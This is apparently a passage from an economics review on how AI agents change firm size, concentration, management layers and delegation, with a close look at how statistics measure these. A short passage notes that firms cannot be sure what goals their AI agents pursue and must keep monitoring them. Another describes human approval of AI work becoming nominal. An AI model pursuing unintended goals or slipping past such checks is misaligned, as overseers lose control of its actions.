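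It is unclear how strong this loop would be. Hadfield and Koh note that when firms use data to make predictions, each extra piece of data helps less than the last. They argue that agents will keep improving with more data, but they don't measure this. The loop also depends on who keeps the data. If an AI supplier can learn from all its clients' claims, the supplier gains the advantage, and a small insurer can rent the improved AI. Concentration might then rise among firms that sell AI rather than those that use it.

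Hadfield and Koh also question whether the usual limits on firm size apply to AI. People can pass on only part of what they know, and they may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to avoid work. If agents also greatly reduced the cost of combining very different skills in one firm, a few firms operating across many industries could replace many specialised ones. In a model that Koh developed with two other economists, this change happens suddenly once that cost falls far enough.

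But the same chapter warns that developers can't be sure what goals their agents are pursuing. Firms would then have to keep monitoring their agents, which would again limit how large they could grow. This could lead firms either to do more work themselves or to buy more of it from suppliers. A firm can probably inspect its own agents more thoroughly than a supplier's, which favours doing the work itself. But a supplier that specialises in testing agents might inspect them better than the firm or other suppliers could.

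### Keeping codified knowledge current

Once a firm has turned its knowledge into software, someone has to keep that software up to date. *The Headless Firm* argues that the cost of doing so will determine which industries break up into smaller firms. In law, medicine and software, knowledge changes quickly, so the paper predicts that firms will buy from specialists that can spread the cost over many clients. In logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, where methods last longer, it predicts that AI will help large firms grow by making them easier to manage.

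The argument may also favour large firms. Suppose it costs £300,000 a year to keep a system for legal research current. A specialist with 100 clients would spend £3,000 per client. A law firm with 50 offices would spend £6,000 per office, but might prefer to pay more and keep control. Both are spreading a fixed cost, as CVS did when it changed its insurance checks. Rapid change raises that cost, which favours firms that can spread it across the most clients or offices.

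*The Headless Firm* therefore needs the further claim that updating costs grow faster than the firm does. This is plausible because large firms have more old systems, and a change to one can break another. But CVS changed a process in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year, so a large firm with one standard system can sometimes change faster than thousands of separate owners could. AI that rewrote old software could weaken the claim further. The paper supports the claim with general theories of organisation and doesn't measure updating costs in firms of different sizes.

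Even if the claim is right, the specialists need not be small. One that kept legal research current for every law firm in the country could have very large sales and very few employees. *The Headless Firm* itself predicts a few very large companies that coordinate the work, many tiny specialists, and fewer mid-sized firms. Average employment per firm could then fall while concentration by sales rose, as happened in the imaginary industry where one firm grew and several tiny ones entered.

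## Why firm data can mislead about size and delegation

When average employment per firm falls while concentration by sales rises, a researcher with only one of those figures will misjudge what has happened. The same problem can arise with a single firm. For example, an American accounting firm might have 100 employees, each earning $60,000 a year. If it replaces 40 of them with rented AI and moves 10 to a contractor, and its sales rise by a fifth, the firm has halved by employment but grown by sales.

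If its prices stay the same, the company now does work that would once have taken 120 people. The 50 remaining employees and the contractor's 10 do half of it, so the AI does the work of 60. Suppose the AI costs $0.9 million a year, or $15,000 for each worker's share of the work, and the contractor charges $0.7 million. The company's other purchases, such as office rent, rise from $2 million to $2.4 million.

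| Measure of size | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Sales | $10 million | $12 million | +20% |
| Value added | $8 million | $8 million | None |
| Labour plus compute, by cost | $6 million | $3.9 million | −35% |
| Labour plus compute, by work done | 100 workers' worth | 110 workers' worth | +10% |

(The last two rows leave out the contractor's staff.)

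Value added stays the same because the extra purchases happen to equal the extra sales. If the company ran the AI on its own computers, statisticians would treat the computers as an investment and wouldn't subtract their cost from sales. Value added would then rise to about $8.9 million (before subtracting electricity costs), even though people and machines did the same work.

When a company replaces people with much cheaper AI, its total of labour plus compute falls if the AI is counted by its cost and rises if it is counted by the work it does. The first total shows what the company spends on getting work done, while the second, which is the measure used in the hierarchy models, shows how much work the company organises.

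The company's place in the firm size distribution changes too. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that 2.4% of American employers have at least 100 employees and 5% have at least 50. By employees, the company therefore drops from the top 2.4% to the top 5%. By sales, it moves up past every firm that sells between $10 million and $12 million. It was already above the average employer, which had receipts of about $8.2 million in 2023 (Census Bureau, 2025).

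### What counts as one firm

"Firm" has more than one official meaning. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* uses "enterprise" for all the domestic establishments under one owner, and "firm" for the part of an enterprise in a single industry and area. A company with one site of 60 people in Ohio and another of 40 in Texas is two establishments and one enterprise, but it appears as a firm in both states' tables. Adding up the states therefore gives too many firms, as the U.S. Department of Commerce warns. Each state's table also assigns the company a size class based on its total workforce of 100, not on the number it employs in that state.

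Payroll can even determine which industry a company is counted in. In tables for 2012 to 2015, the Census Bureau assigned each enterprise to the sector in which it paid the most wages. Suppose the Ohio office did accounting, the Texas office ran training courses, and everyone who left worked in Ohio. Under that rule, the company would be reclassified as a training business, and all its sales would be counted in that industry, even if most still came from accounting.

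Adding up company accounts can also overstate the sales of a business group, meaning several legally separate companies under one owner. The owner could put the AI in a new company and have the old company rent it for $0.9 million. Customers would still pay the group $12 million, but the two companies' sales would add up to $12.9 million. Researchers who use company accounts need to know whether the accounts cover one legal company or the whole group.

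### People and sales that the statistics miss

American business statistics count the people on a company's domestic payroll in the pay period that includes 12 March, so a contractor's workers count towards the contractor's size. If a company loses 50 employees and its contractor gains ten, the two businesses together lose 40. If those ten people worked for themselves instead, they could become ten businesses without employees, which the main annual count of employers leaves out.

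In 2023, American businesses without employees took in $1.8 trillion, or 3.6% of all business receipts. The U.S. Census Bureau describes the same sum as 6.4% of GDP, but this overstates these businesses' importance because it compares receipts with value added.

The legal form of a one-person business partly determines whether it counts as having an employee. The payroll count includes a corporation's salaried executives but leaves out sole proprietors and partners. A founder who works alone with a thousand AI agents therefore counts as an employee only if she incorporates and pays herself a salary. If a change in tax rules led more founders to do so, the number of one-person employers could rise, and the rise could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

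Counting foreign staff makes a large difference to the measured size of the biggest companies. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises, 2023* (2025) puts these companies' worldwide employment at 43.9 million, with 14.0 million (31.9%) abroad. If the example company had moved the ten people's work to its own subsidiary in India, domestic statistics would still show 50 employees, but its worldwide accounts would show 60.

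Sales figures also arrive later than employee figures. The Census Bureau publishes its employer count two to two and a half years after the year it covers, and includes receipts only for years ending in 2 and 7. If the company had changed in 2023, these tables could have shown the fall in employees by 2026, but the rise in sales could not appear until the 2027 figures, due around the end of 2029.

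Some of the sales figures also depend on payroll. For businesses with several establishments in industries outside the five-yearly economic census, the Census Bureau estimates receipts from the ratio of payroll to receipts. The example company originally had $1.67 in sales for every dollar of payroll. If the Bureau applied that ratio to the company's new payroll of $3 million, it would estimate sales of $5 million instead of $12 million. The error would be smaller if the ratio came from firms that had also replaced people with AI, but the method is still likely to hide large sales by firms with small payrolls.

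### Listed companies and local markets

Researchers often use data on listed companies because their accounts are public. Schlingemann and Stulz (2022), in *Have exchange-listed firms become less important for the economy?*, found that these companies contribute less to American employment and GDP than they did in the 1970s, and that a company's stock market value is now a much worse guide to how many people it employs. Coverage also varies by industry. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Has the Stock Market Become Less Representative of the Economy?*, listed companies employed 79.6% of manufacturing workers in 2019 but only 3.6% of workers in education and health services.

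Data that omit some companies can make an industry look more or less concentrated than it is. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, gives the example of Cargill, a large private company. Leaving Cargill's sales out of an industry's total makes the shares of the leading firms still in the data look too high. But if Cargill is one of the industry's leaders, the leaders' combined share can look too low.

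In a 2023 note for the Federal Reserve, Decker and Williams compared a widely used database of listed companies with the economic census and urged caution about using the database to measure concentration. In one comparison, the correlations between the two sources were only 0.10 to 0.15 for the share of the top four or top eight firms, and slightly below zero for a measure based on every firm's squared share. This weakens the evidence in *Scale without Mass*, which measured concentration from public companies. It matters less for Gulati and colleagues' study of collaboration software, which compared public companies with one another, though its results may not apply to private ones.

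Measured concentration also depends on how large an area the market covers. The Conversable Economist (2021) blog points out that a shopper with three or four supermarket chains nearby may gain little from different chains in other regions. Suppose the example company and one rival each sell $10 million of accounting in one city, and a local firm sells $8 million in another. If the company wins its extra $2 million from customers in the second city, its share across both cities rises from 36% to 43%. But the local firm's share of the second city falls from 100% to 75%, so customers there have more choice even though concentration across both cities has risen.

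### How researchers measure who decides

Suppose the example company began with one head, nine managers and 90 other staff, and that everyone who left was one of the other staff. In its personnel records, each manager's span of control would fall from 10 people to 4.4, and managers, including the head, would rise from 10% of employees to 20%, so the company would look more top-heavy. But if the AI counts as 60 workers, each manager's span has risen to 11.

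Personnel records list who reports to whom, which makes them the most exact source on spans of control and layers of management, except that they leave out AI agents. A company could add its agents to the organisation chart, each under a responsible person, but the number of agents would mean little because a programmer can divide the same work among six agents or six hundred. It would be more useful to record how much work each manager's agents do and how often they need attention.

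Few firms share such records, so researchers also infer layers from occupations, as Caliendo and his co-authors did with French manufacturers. Occupational codes can cover every employee over many years, but they show only rank. If the nine managers stopped supervising and worked full time on difficult accounts, their codes might stay the same. If AI replaced the managers, the data would show one fewer layer, even if staff passed their hardest problems up to the AI as they had to the managers.

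Job titles on professional networks are more up to date and cover many companies, but they depend on who has a profile and what people call themselves. An "AI operations manager", for example, may manage nobody. The source of the total employee count can matter as much as the titles, as it did for Gulati and colleagues.

None of these sources records authority directly, so researchers ask managers about it, as Bloom and colleagues did. Managers can more easily give accurate answers about one specific decision. Kristina McElheran's *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms* (2014), for instance, focused on purchases of information technology.

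Survey questions written before AI may ask about decisions that no longer matter much. A manager at the example company might keep full authority to hire staff while head office controls how much AI each team can rent. If most new work goes to AI, she has lost influence, but her answer to a question about hiring authority would stay the same. Surveys should also ask who can rent AI agents, change their instructions, approve their work and overrule them.

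Formal authority can differ from actual authority, a distinction that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made prominent in economics in 1997. Suppose an employee must approve every set of accounts that an AI prepares, and she approves 98% of them. She has formal authority over all of them, but the approval rate alone can't show whether the AI is nearly always right or she has stopped checking.

The company could find out by having her prepare a random sample of accounts before she sees the AI's version, or by adding known errors to the AI's version and counting how many she catches. If she misses most of them, actual authority has passed to whoever sets up the AI. That could be a more senior manager or the AI's supplier, and a survey of the company's managers would miss the supplier.

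### How researchers measure AI use

Researchers who want to link AI to any of these outcomes need to know which firms use it, but survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The Bureau then changed this to "any of its business functions", and the reported share of users jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

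The example company could have answered yes to both questions, because its AI does the accounting it sells. A factory whose sales team used AI might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that the old wording was unclear for software companies, which don't make "goods" the way a factory does.

The new wording changed comparisons between firms as well as the overall figure. Based on the increases Allen reports, measured AI use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Professional firms had been nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI, but were less than three times as likely under the new wording. The link between AI use and firm size also became stronger. A researcher who ignored the new wording could easily mistake these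 shifts for a surge of AI in factories and large firms.

The wording does not explain every difference between surveys. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists calculated that if the same pattern held in America, at least 34% of firms should have reported using AI in response to the new question, about double the share that did. European statisticians list eight specific technologies in their survey, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

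Surveys also count different things. For late 2025, Allen compares estimates that 18% of firms used AI, that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI. Much of the gap arises because large firms, which employ most workers, are more likely to use AI. If the example company were the only AI user among ten firms, and the other nine had ten employees each, 10% of firms would use AI, but 53% of employees would work at a firm that did. If half of the company's people used AI themselves, 26% of all employees would be users.

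Weighting by employment can make measured AI use fall when AI replaces people. Suppose AI takes over so much of the example company's work that it shrinks from 100 employees to 50. The share of the ten firms' employees who work for an AI user then falls to 36%.

A yes-or-no question also does not distinguish this company from one where a single person drafts emails with a chatbot. Firms and workers can also give different answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that staff at some firms used AI even though their employer had not formally adopted it, while other firms had adopted it but their staff did not use it in their tasks.

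Job advertisements avoid the problem of survey wording but have others. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that almost 6% of firms had posted an advertisement mentioning AI by the end of 2025. Among the 1% of firms that advertised most, half had. Some of that gap would appear even if every advertisement were equally likely to mention AI. If each had a 1% chance, a firm with two advertisements would have a 2% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 200 would have an 87% chance. The example company might not count, because it rents its AI and has stopped hiring.

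Spending records, such as those of the payments company Ramp, show who pays for AI and how much. They miss free tools and AI bundled with other software, and they cover only that company's customers. A fall in prices can also look like a fall in use. Official surveys of capital spending miss rented AI, because it counts as a running cost rather than an investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could include both kinds of spending in their study of information technology, but the Census Bureau survey that recorded them ran only from 2003 to 2013.

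Usage logs come closest to showing what people do. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) uses anonymous data, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, to count people who spend at least 90 minutes a month on the main AI services. It groups them by county, not by firm. Nobody is at a keyboard when an AI agent processes accounts in a data centre, so logs like these could miss an agent doing the work of 60 people at the example company and record only a few employees asking a chatbot for help.

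### Why AI users differ from other firms

Large firms are more likely to use AI. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, about twice the overall rate. If large firms also grow faster for other reasons, AI can seem to cause growth when it has no effect. Suppose there are equal numbers of large and small firms, and that with or without AI the large ones grow by 5% and the small ones by 1%. If 40% of the large firms and 10% of the small ones use AI, the users grow by 4.2% on average and the others by 2.6%.

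Comparing firms of similar size removes the effect of size but leaves other differences. Younger firms tend to be smaller and to be active users of AI, so age can partly hide the link between size and AI use. Tambe (2024) argues in *Measuring AI Inputs* that what a firm has already built up affects how well it can develop and use AI. A company with good records and capable engineers might have grown faster than others even without AI.

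Researchers should also sort firms by their size before they adopted AI. The example company moved from the class with 100 to 249 employees to the class with 50 to 99. If researchers re-sorted firms each year, the larger class would appear to lose 100 jobs and the smaller class to gain 50, even though no small firm had hired anybody.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms over time to study information technology, which removes lasting differences between firms from the comparison. A better method is to match each new user with a similar firm that had the same earlier growth, roughly as Gulati and colleagues did. Neither method accounts for whatever prompted a firm to adopt AI. If a new chief executive brings in AI and closes two departments in the same month, researchers can't separate the two decisions in the data.

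To estimate how AI affects firm size, researchers might offer free AI and training to randomly chosen small firms, then compare all the firms that got the offer with all those that didn't. Suppose 60% of the first group and 20% of the second adopt AI, and the first group ends up with 2% fewer employees on average. If the offer affected firms only through AI, adoption reduced employment by about 5% on average in the firms that adopted because of the offer. Large firms could instead introduce AI at randomly chosen offices. That would be a good test of how AI affects approval limits and the number of people each manager supervises, but not of how it affects the size of the whole firm.

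Even a good comparison between firms needs industry totals beside it. If the example company takes its extra $2 million in sales from an equal-sized rival, their sales then differ by $4 million, but the industry's total sales haven't changed.

### Measuring AI as an input

Chatterji and colleagues propose treating AI as a separate input, with its own quantity and rental price. They write about AI more capable than people in most fields, but the idea also works for weaker systems. Their starting point is

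Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and I is the "intelligence" that AI supplies. A is overall productivity, and F describes how the firm combines its inputs. Intelligence appears twice because AI can do work itself and can also improve how the firm uses everything else.

For the example company, this would mean recording 50 employees and 60 workers' worth of AI at $15,000 each. Both the quantity and the price are necessary because the AI costs $0.9 million, but the same work would have cost $3.6 million in wages. In a competitive market, the rental price reflects what one more unit of AI would add, so total spending can be a poor guide to what all the AI adds. Spending is a worse guide while firms are still reorganising, because the cost of changing how they work can make the price differ from what another unit adds.

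Chatterji and his co-authors also suggest treating a firm as a network of production steps instead of a single process. A researcher would then record where AI enters and what happens afterwards. AI might let the example company prepare twice as many accounts, but if its staff could check only a fifth more, sales would rise by only a fifth. Chatterji and his co-authors expect larger gains near the end of a process, where fewer later steps can hold the work up.

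A firm's own performance data can become misleading when the firm adopts AI. Firms can more easily hand a task to AI if they can state its goal precisely, so AI is likely to take over the tasks that firms already measure well. The number of accounts completed, for example, will then mostly reflect the AI's work, while the remaining employees spend more time on work that few firms measure, such as reassuring a worried client.

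The paper poses research questions but doesn't design a survey. As more immediate steps, EIG (2026), an American research organisation, suggests asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year and adding occupations to the government's quarterly workforce data. The yearly questions would reach a large sample of firms that already report many other characteristics. The occupation data could help show whether AI is replacing supervisors or the people they supervise.

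New firms may provide the earliest evidence, because they have no old procedures to replace. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI could change the size distribution of entering firms and let startups do more with less capital. To test this, researchers could compare each year's new firms by employees, sales, money raised and spending on AI. They would need to include businesses without employees and track them when they incorporate. Otherwise a business that was several years old would look like a new employer when its founder incorporated it and put herself on the payroll.

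## What firms that use AI show so far

Large firms use AI more than small ones, but the clearest job growth after adoption is in small firms that spend heavily on it. Startups that build their business around AI employ fewer people than similar startups. After firms adopt AI, managers' share of employees falls in some studies and rises in others, and almost no studies measure who gained authority. Most of the data end in early 2026 or before, when firms used AI mainly for advice, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effects of autonomous agents.

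### Which firms use AI

A quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was 19.8% at the start of May, when it was 32% among firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. The Census Bureau found that use had risen since December only among firms with at least 20 employees, and Lichtenberg reports that growth later slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten.

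Small firms are falling further behind large ones, even though they can rent the same models. One reason may be the cost of connecting AI to a firm's own work. Another is that many of the smallest businesses are in trades such as catering or building, where there is less knowledge work to automate.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

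Among firms that pay for AI, smaller ones tend to spend more on it per employee. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links payment records from Ramp to online career profiles for 21,559 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, and ranks adopters by spending per employee. The top third spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month and had 27 employees before adopting. The other adopters spent $2.78 and had 193 employees.

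### Whether firms grow after adopting AI

Kharazian and colleagues found that, over the two years after adoption, firms that spent heavily on AI had on average 10.2% more employees than if they had grown like similar firms that adopted later. Light spenders showed no clear change. The heavy spenders' growth was close to zero at first and reached about 32% after eighteen months.

Comparing early adopters with later ones is better than comparing them with firms that never adopted, because adopters were already growing faster. But there are reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the growth. A typical heavy spender paid about $900 a month for AI at the start. For such a firm, growth of 10% means about 2.7 extra people, who would cost roughly $340,000 a year at its average salary. AI can be worth far more than it costs, but a simpler explanation for part of the result is that firms buy AI when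 they are about to expand. A startup that has just raised money can afford both AI and new staff, and venture capital investors had backed 34% of adopters but only 9.5% of the firms that never adopted.

The measure of AI intensity could also exaggerate the effect. It divides a firm's AI spending in its first three months of use by the number of employees it had before adoption. If a ten-person firm hires ten more people in those months and buys everybody a subscription, it looks twice as AI-intensive as it would have without hiring, which could put it in the heavy group. Employment was only 2% higher after three months, so this can't directly explain much, but firms that have started to grow often keep growing.

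Heavy spenders also employed only about 5% of the workers at firms that adopted AI. Even if AI caused all of the heavy spenders' growth, it would have raised total employment at adopting firms by only about half a percent.

If AI lets firms grow without adding staff in proportion ("scale without mass"), sales per employee should rise, but there is little sign of this so far in big companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large listed companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. The gains may not have arrived yet, or they may be hidden because, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may be more eager to adopt AI. Castellacci (2026) reviewed 44 firm-level studies in *From the firm- to the application-level* and described the estimated effects on productivity as positive on average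 but still limited.

The Census Bureau's survey results differ slightly. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that had integrated AI more broadly performed better, while firms that used it in more of their business functions were more likely to have lost employees. That looks like scale without mass, but these are correlations at one point in time. Only 2% of AI users said AI had reduced their employment, and 66% said they used it to help people with their tasks. Managers who stop replacing people who leave might not report that as a reduction.

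Before generative AI, firms that invested more in AI grew more in both sales and employment. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) studied American listed firms from 2010 to 2018, measuring AI investment by the share of employees with skills such as machine learning. One standard deviation more investment was associated with a 19.5% increase in sales and an 18.1% increase in employment, so sales per employee barely changed. The firms grew mainly by launching new products. Those that gained most were already large, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. But large employers had an advantage in those years because firms had to hire scarce specialists to use AI, which a firm that rents a finished model doesn't need to do.

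AI also seems to have replaced some outside suppliers. In separate research that Kharazian and colleagues describe, Ryan Stevens found that firms that had spent a lot on online freelancers adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. AI therefore appears to cost far less than the labour it replaces, although firms may have dropped some of the work altogether. If AI mainly made it easier to find and use suppliers, one would expect freelance spending to rise instead. A firm that replaces freelancers with AI and keeps its sales has higher value added without hiring anyone.

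### New firms and very small ones

More people are launching products alone. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) counted 29,326 new entries in 2022 and 41,169 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025 the number was nearly twice its earlier level. Solo founders accounted for a disproportionate part of the increase, but teams still led among the highest-ranked products. A launched product may never earn anything, so these figures measure the number of new ventures but not their sales.

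Founding teams have become only slightly smaller. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared new firms in areas with high and low levels of AI before and after ChatGPT's release. New firms had a little over two executives on average, and in high-AI areas this number fell by 0.016 relative to low-AI areas, which is one fewer executive for every 62 new firms.

The differences are much larger among startups that build their business around AI. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studied companies from the startup programme Y Combinator and other American startups with venture capital, all from 2020 to 2024. AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry, but investors valued them about as highly. For example, if an ordinary startup has 20 employees and is worth $30 million, its AI-native equivalent would have 15 employees and be worth about the same,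 which is about $2 million per employee instead of $1.5 million.

The 25% figure probably overstates the usual difference. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a gap of 25% among the Y Combinator companies but only 12% in the wider sample. AI-native firms may also make products that need fewer salespeople or support staff than those of other startups in their industry. In that case, an ordinary firm that adopted AI would not shrink to the same size.

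Investors seem to be adjusting to smaller companies. Researchers at UNC Kenan-Flagler found that venture capital firms were backing more startups in the fields most exposed to generative AI, but giving each one less money (UNC Kenan-Flagler, 2026). One of the researchers, Elena Simintzi, described the result as "not more jobs, but more firms".

The evidence for very small firms with very large revenue is still mostly anecdotal. The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025) describes a startup called Sailplane that had six people and planned to have no more than ten by the end of the year. The founder of another startup, Lex, spent about 70% of his time on engineering and suspected that he would have to give this up if he hired many more people. These founders want to stay small, but plenty of young companies have six employees, and journalists look for striking cases. Kim and Koning's comparison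 is more systematic, but it uses valuations, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. Enthusiasm for AI can raise a valuation long before the company has large sales.

### Junior staff and managers

Two studies of junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI reach opposite conclusions. In the first, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online career profiles to follow about 281,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. The fall came mostly from hiring fewer juniors. Adopters lost or dismissed juniors at a lower rate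 than other firms did, and promoted slightly more of them.

Kharazian and colleagues, by contrast, found that entry-level employment rose by 12% at heavy spenders, a little faster than total employment. The number of managers and other senior staff also rose, by about 7%, but their share of employees fell by 1.5 percentage points.

Investment in the older form of AI was also associated with flatter firms. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) found that between 2010 and 2018, listed firms outside the technology sector that invested more in AI came to have slightly more junior staff and slightly fewer managers.

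| | Firms | Junior staff | Managers and senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Listed firms, 2010 to 2018 | Share up 1.6% | Middle managers' share down 0.8%, senior managers' down 0.7% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms advertising for AI roles, up to 2025 | Number down 9% | Number still on its earlier trend |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Light spenders, up to early 2026 | Share down 0.5 points | Share up 0.7 points |
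| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy spenders, up to early 2026 | Share up 1.1 points | Share down 1.5 points |
| Kim and Koning | AI-native startups, 2020 to 2024 | Share about 15% lower | Managers' share about 15% lower |

The studies of generative AI disagree less than they seem to. The balance of staff shifted from junior towards senior both in Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters and in the firms that spent lightly on AI in Kharazian and colleagues' data. The adopters are about five times as large as the other firms in their study, and the light spenders are nearly twice as large as firms that never adopted. The balance shifted towards juniors only in the heavy spenders, which are mostly small, young and growing. The effect on juniors may therefore depend on whether a firm uses AI to expand or to do the same work with fewer recruits.

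None of these studies measures the span of control, which is the number of people who report to each manager. If managers' share of employees falls, the average span has probably widened, but data on seniority can't confirm this.

### Coordination work

Firms started asking for fewer coordination skills soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Skill Deprioritization* examined job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Companies where generative AI could do more of the work reduced their demand for coordination skills by 21.3% relative to less exposed companies, and for skills in dividing up tasks by 23%. Their demand for skills in monitoring people also fell. Demand for skills in assigning people to tasks, setting incentives or resolving conflicts showed no clear change.

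These results fit the idea that AI takes over managers' routine coordination and leaves them the harder decisions about people. But few companies could have reorganised within a year, and the researchers treat the results as signs of what firms expected AI to do. The companies most exposed to AI may also have had other reasons to hire fewer coordinators in 2023.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), a study of programmers, provides better evidence of what people do once they have AI. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gave its coding assistant Copilot free to developers who worked on highly ranked open-source projects, and the study compared them with developers who didn't get it. According to MIT Sloan, the study covered 187,000 developers from a year before Copilot's launch to two years after, and those with access did 24.9% less project management.

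Access depended on a project's ranking, not on a company's plans to expand or cut costs, which removes one of the main problems with the firm studies. However, open-source projects often have no formal managers. The result therefore shows that AI can reduce the time people spend on coordination, but not that a company would respond by removing a layer of management or giving each manager more staff.

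### Surveys and announcements of flatter firms

Many people believe that companies are already removing management layers because of AI. The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry. About 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the past year (Goldman 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*).

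That figure is weak evidence. It measures the share of employees, so big companies count for more. If a company with 10,000 staff removed one layer in one division, all 10,000 could truthfully say yes. Nobody counted the layers before and after. Companies also trim layers when they merge or need to save money, so without a comparison with companies that don't use AI, there is no way to know what AI contributed.

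Company announcements have a similar problem. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating them as causal evidence, because growth, restructuring and the wider economy can also change the number of layers in a firm's hierarchy. For example, the internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its workforce in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal work and auditing. But he also said that the company had a record number of vacancies, so the fall in employment may not last, and any chief executive has reasons to present layoffs as a strategy.

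Some evidence points the other way, but it is also weak. O'Reilly cites a 2026 survey of 600 engineering leaders as showing no early signs that management roles are shrinking. More than half of the respondents were engineering managers, and managers who have lost their jobs are less likely to answer such a survey. Goldman herself says flattening is still far from mainstream. She reports that a training company's chief executive sees the biggest changes at companies that adopt new technology quickly and already have sophisticated digital systems.

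### Who gains authority

If AI advice let junior staff do work that used to need experience, employers should have started to include that work in advertisements for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior job advertisements from firms that adopted AI, but tasks typical of senior staff did not measurably take their place. Juniors therefore lost some of their old work without clearly gaining harder problems to solve.

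People may still need less help with the work they have. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) cites research in which managers had more free time because their staff took questions to AI instead of to them. Problem-solving is then more decentralised if a worker and her AI adviser are counted as one unit, but not if the AI's answers count as help.

Codifying knowledge at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped employees solve problems and also strengthened the firm's position. In 2025 the firm gave an AI assistant from the software company SAP access to 200,000 pages of its own records about moving clients to new software. Castellacci, who takes the case from a World Economic Forum report, writes that coding errors halved and that consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. The figures presumably come from KPMG. Consultants could use what colleagues had learned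 on earlier projects without having to find and ask them. But a consultant who left to start a rival business could buy only the assistant, because KPMG owns the archive.

There is hardly any evidence on how AI changes who makes decisions in firms. An executive at the consulting firm West Monroe told Goldman that thanks to AI, "CEOs know things as fast as anyone in the team." If that is true, chief executives need to delegate less, as in the theory of Acemoglu and his co-authors. But this is one adviser's opinion, and a chief executive who knows more may still let others decide.

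### How autonomous and knowledgeable AI is in practice

Until at least early 2026, most office workers used AI as an adviser. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Three of the researchers work for OpenAI and the other two did the research as its paid contractors, but no outsider could have seen these data. Up to March 2026, nearly all the output came from ChatGPT and similar tools that answer a person's requests, not from agents that carry out tasks on their own. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together.

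Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The model of advice-only AI predicts this, because in it the least knowledgeable workers ask AI while others still ask people.

These records show how organisations used AI, not what it could do. In research that Kharazian and colleagues cite, people made meaningful use of AI in only 33% of computing and mathematical tasks, although it could in theory help with 94%. The records are also old for such a fast-changing technology. ChatGPT Enterprise's text output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI was adding its coding agent, Codex, to the same product. Programming is closest to the model of autonomous AI, because agents can now write and test software by themselves while a person directs several of them.

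AI can also be autonomous in one job and an adviser in another at the same firm. Using data from Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that people more often had AI do the whole task when it was typical of junior jobs, and more often worked with AI when it was typical of senior jobs. This pattern resembles basic autonomous AI, which replaces workers and leaves the exceptions to people.

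Whether AI counts as basic or advanced depends on the firm as well as the technology. In the models, AI's knowledge is the share of a firm's problems that it can solve, and general knowledge doesn't help with many of those problems. An AI system may answer questions about insurance law better than any supervisor in a claims office but be unable to tell which local builders pad their invoices. It might be basic in that office but advanced in a law firm that handles self-contained questions. The same system can also move from basic to advanced when a firm gives it better records, as KPMG did.

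### How the results compare with the predictions

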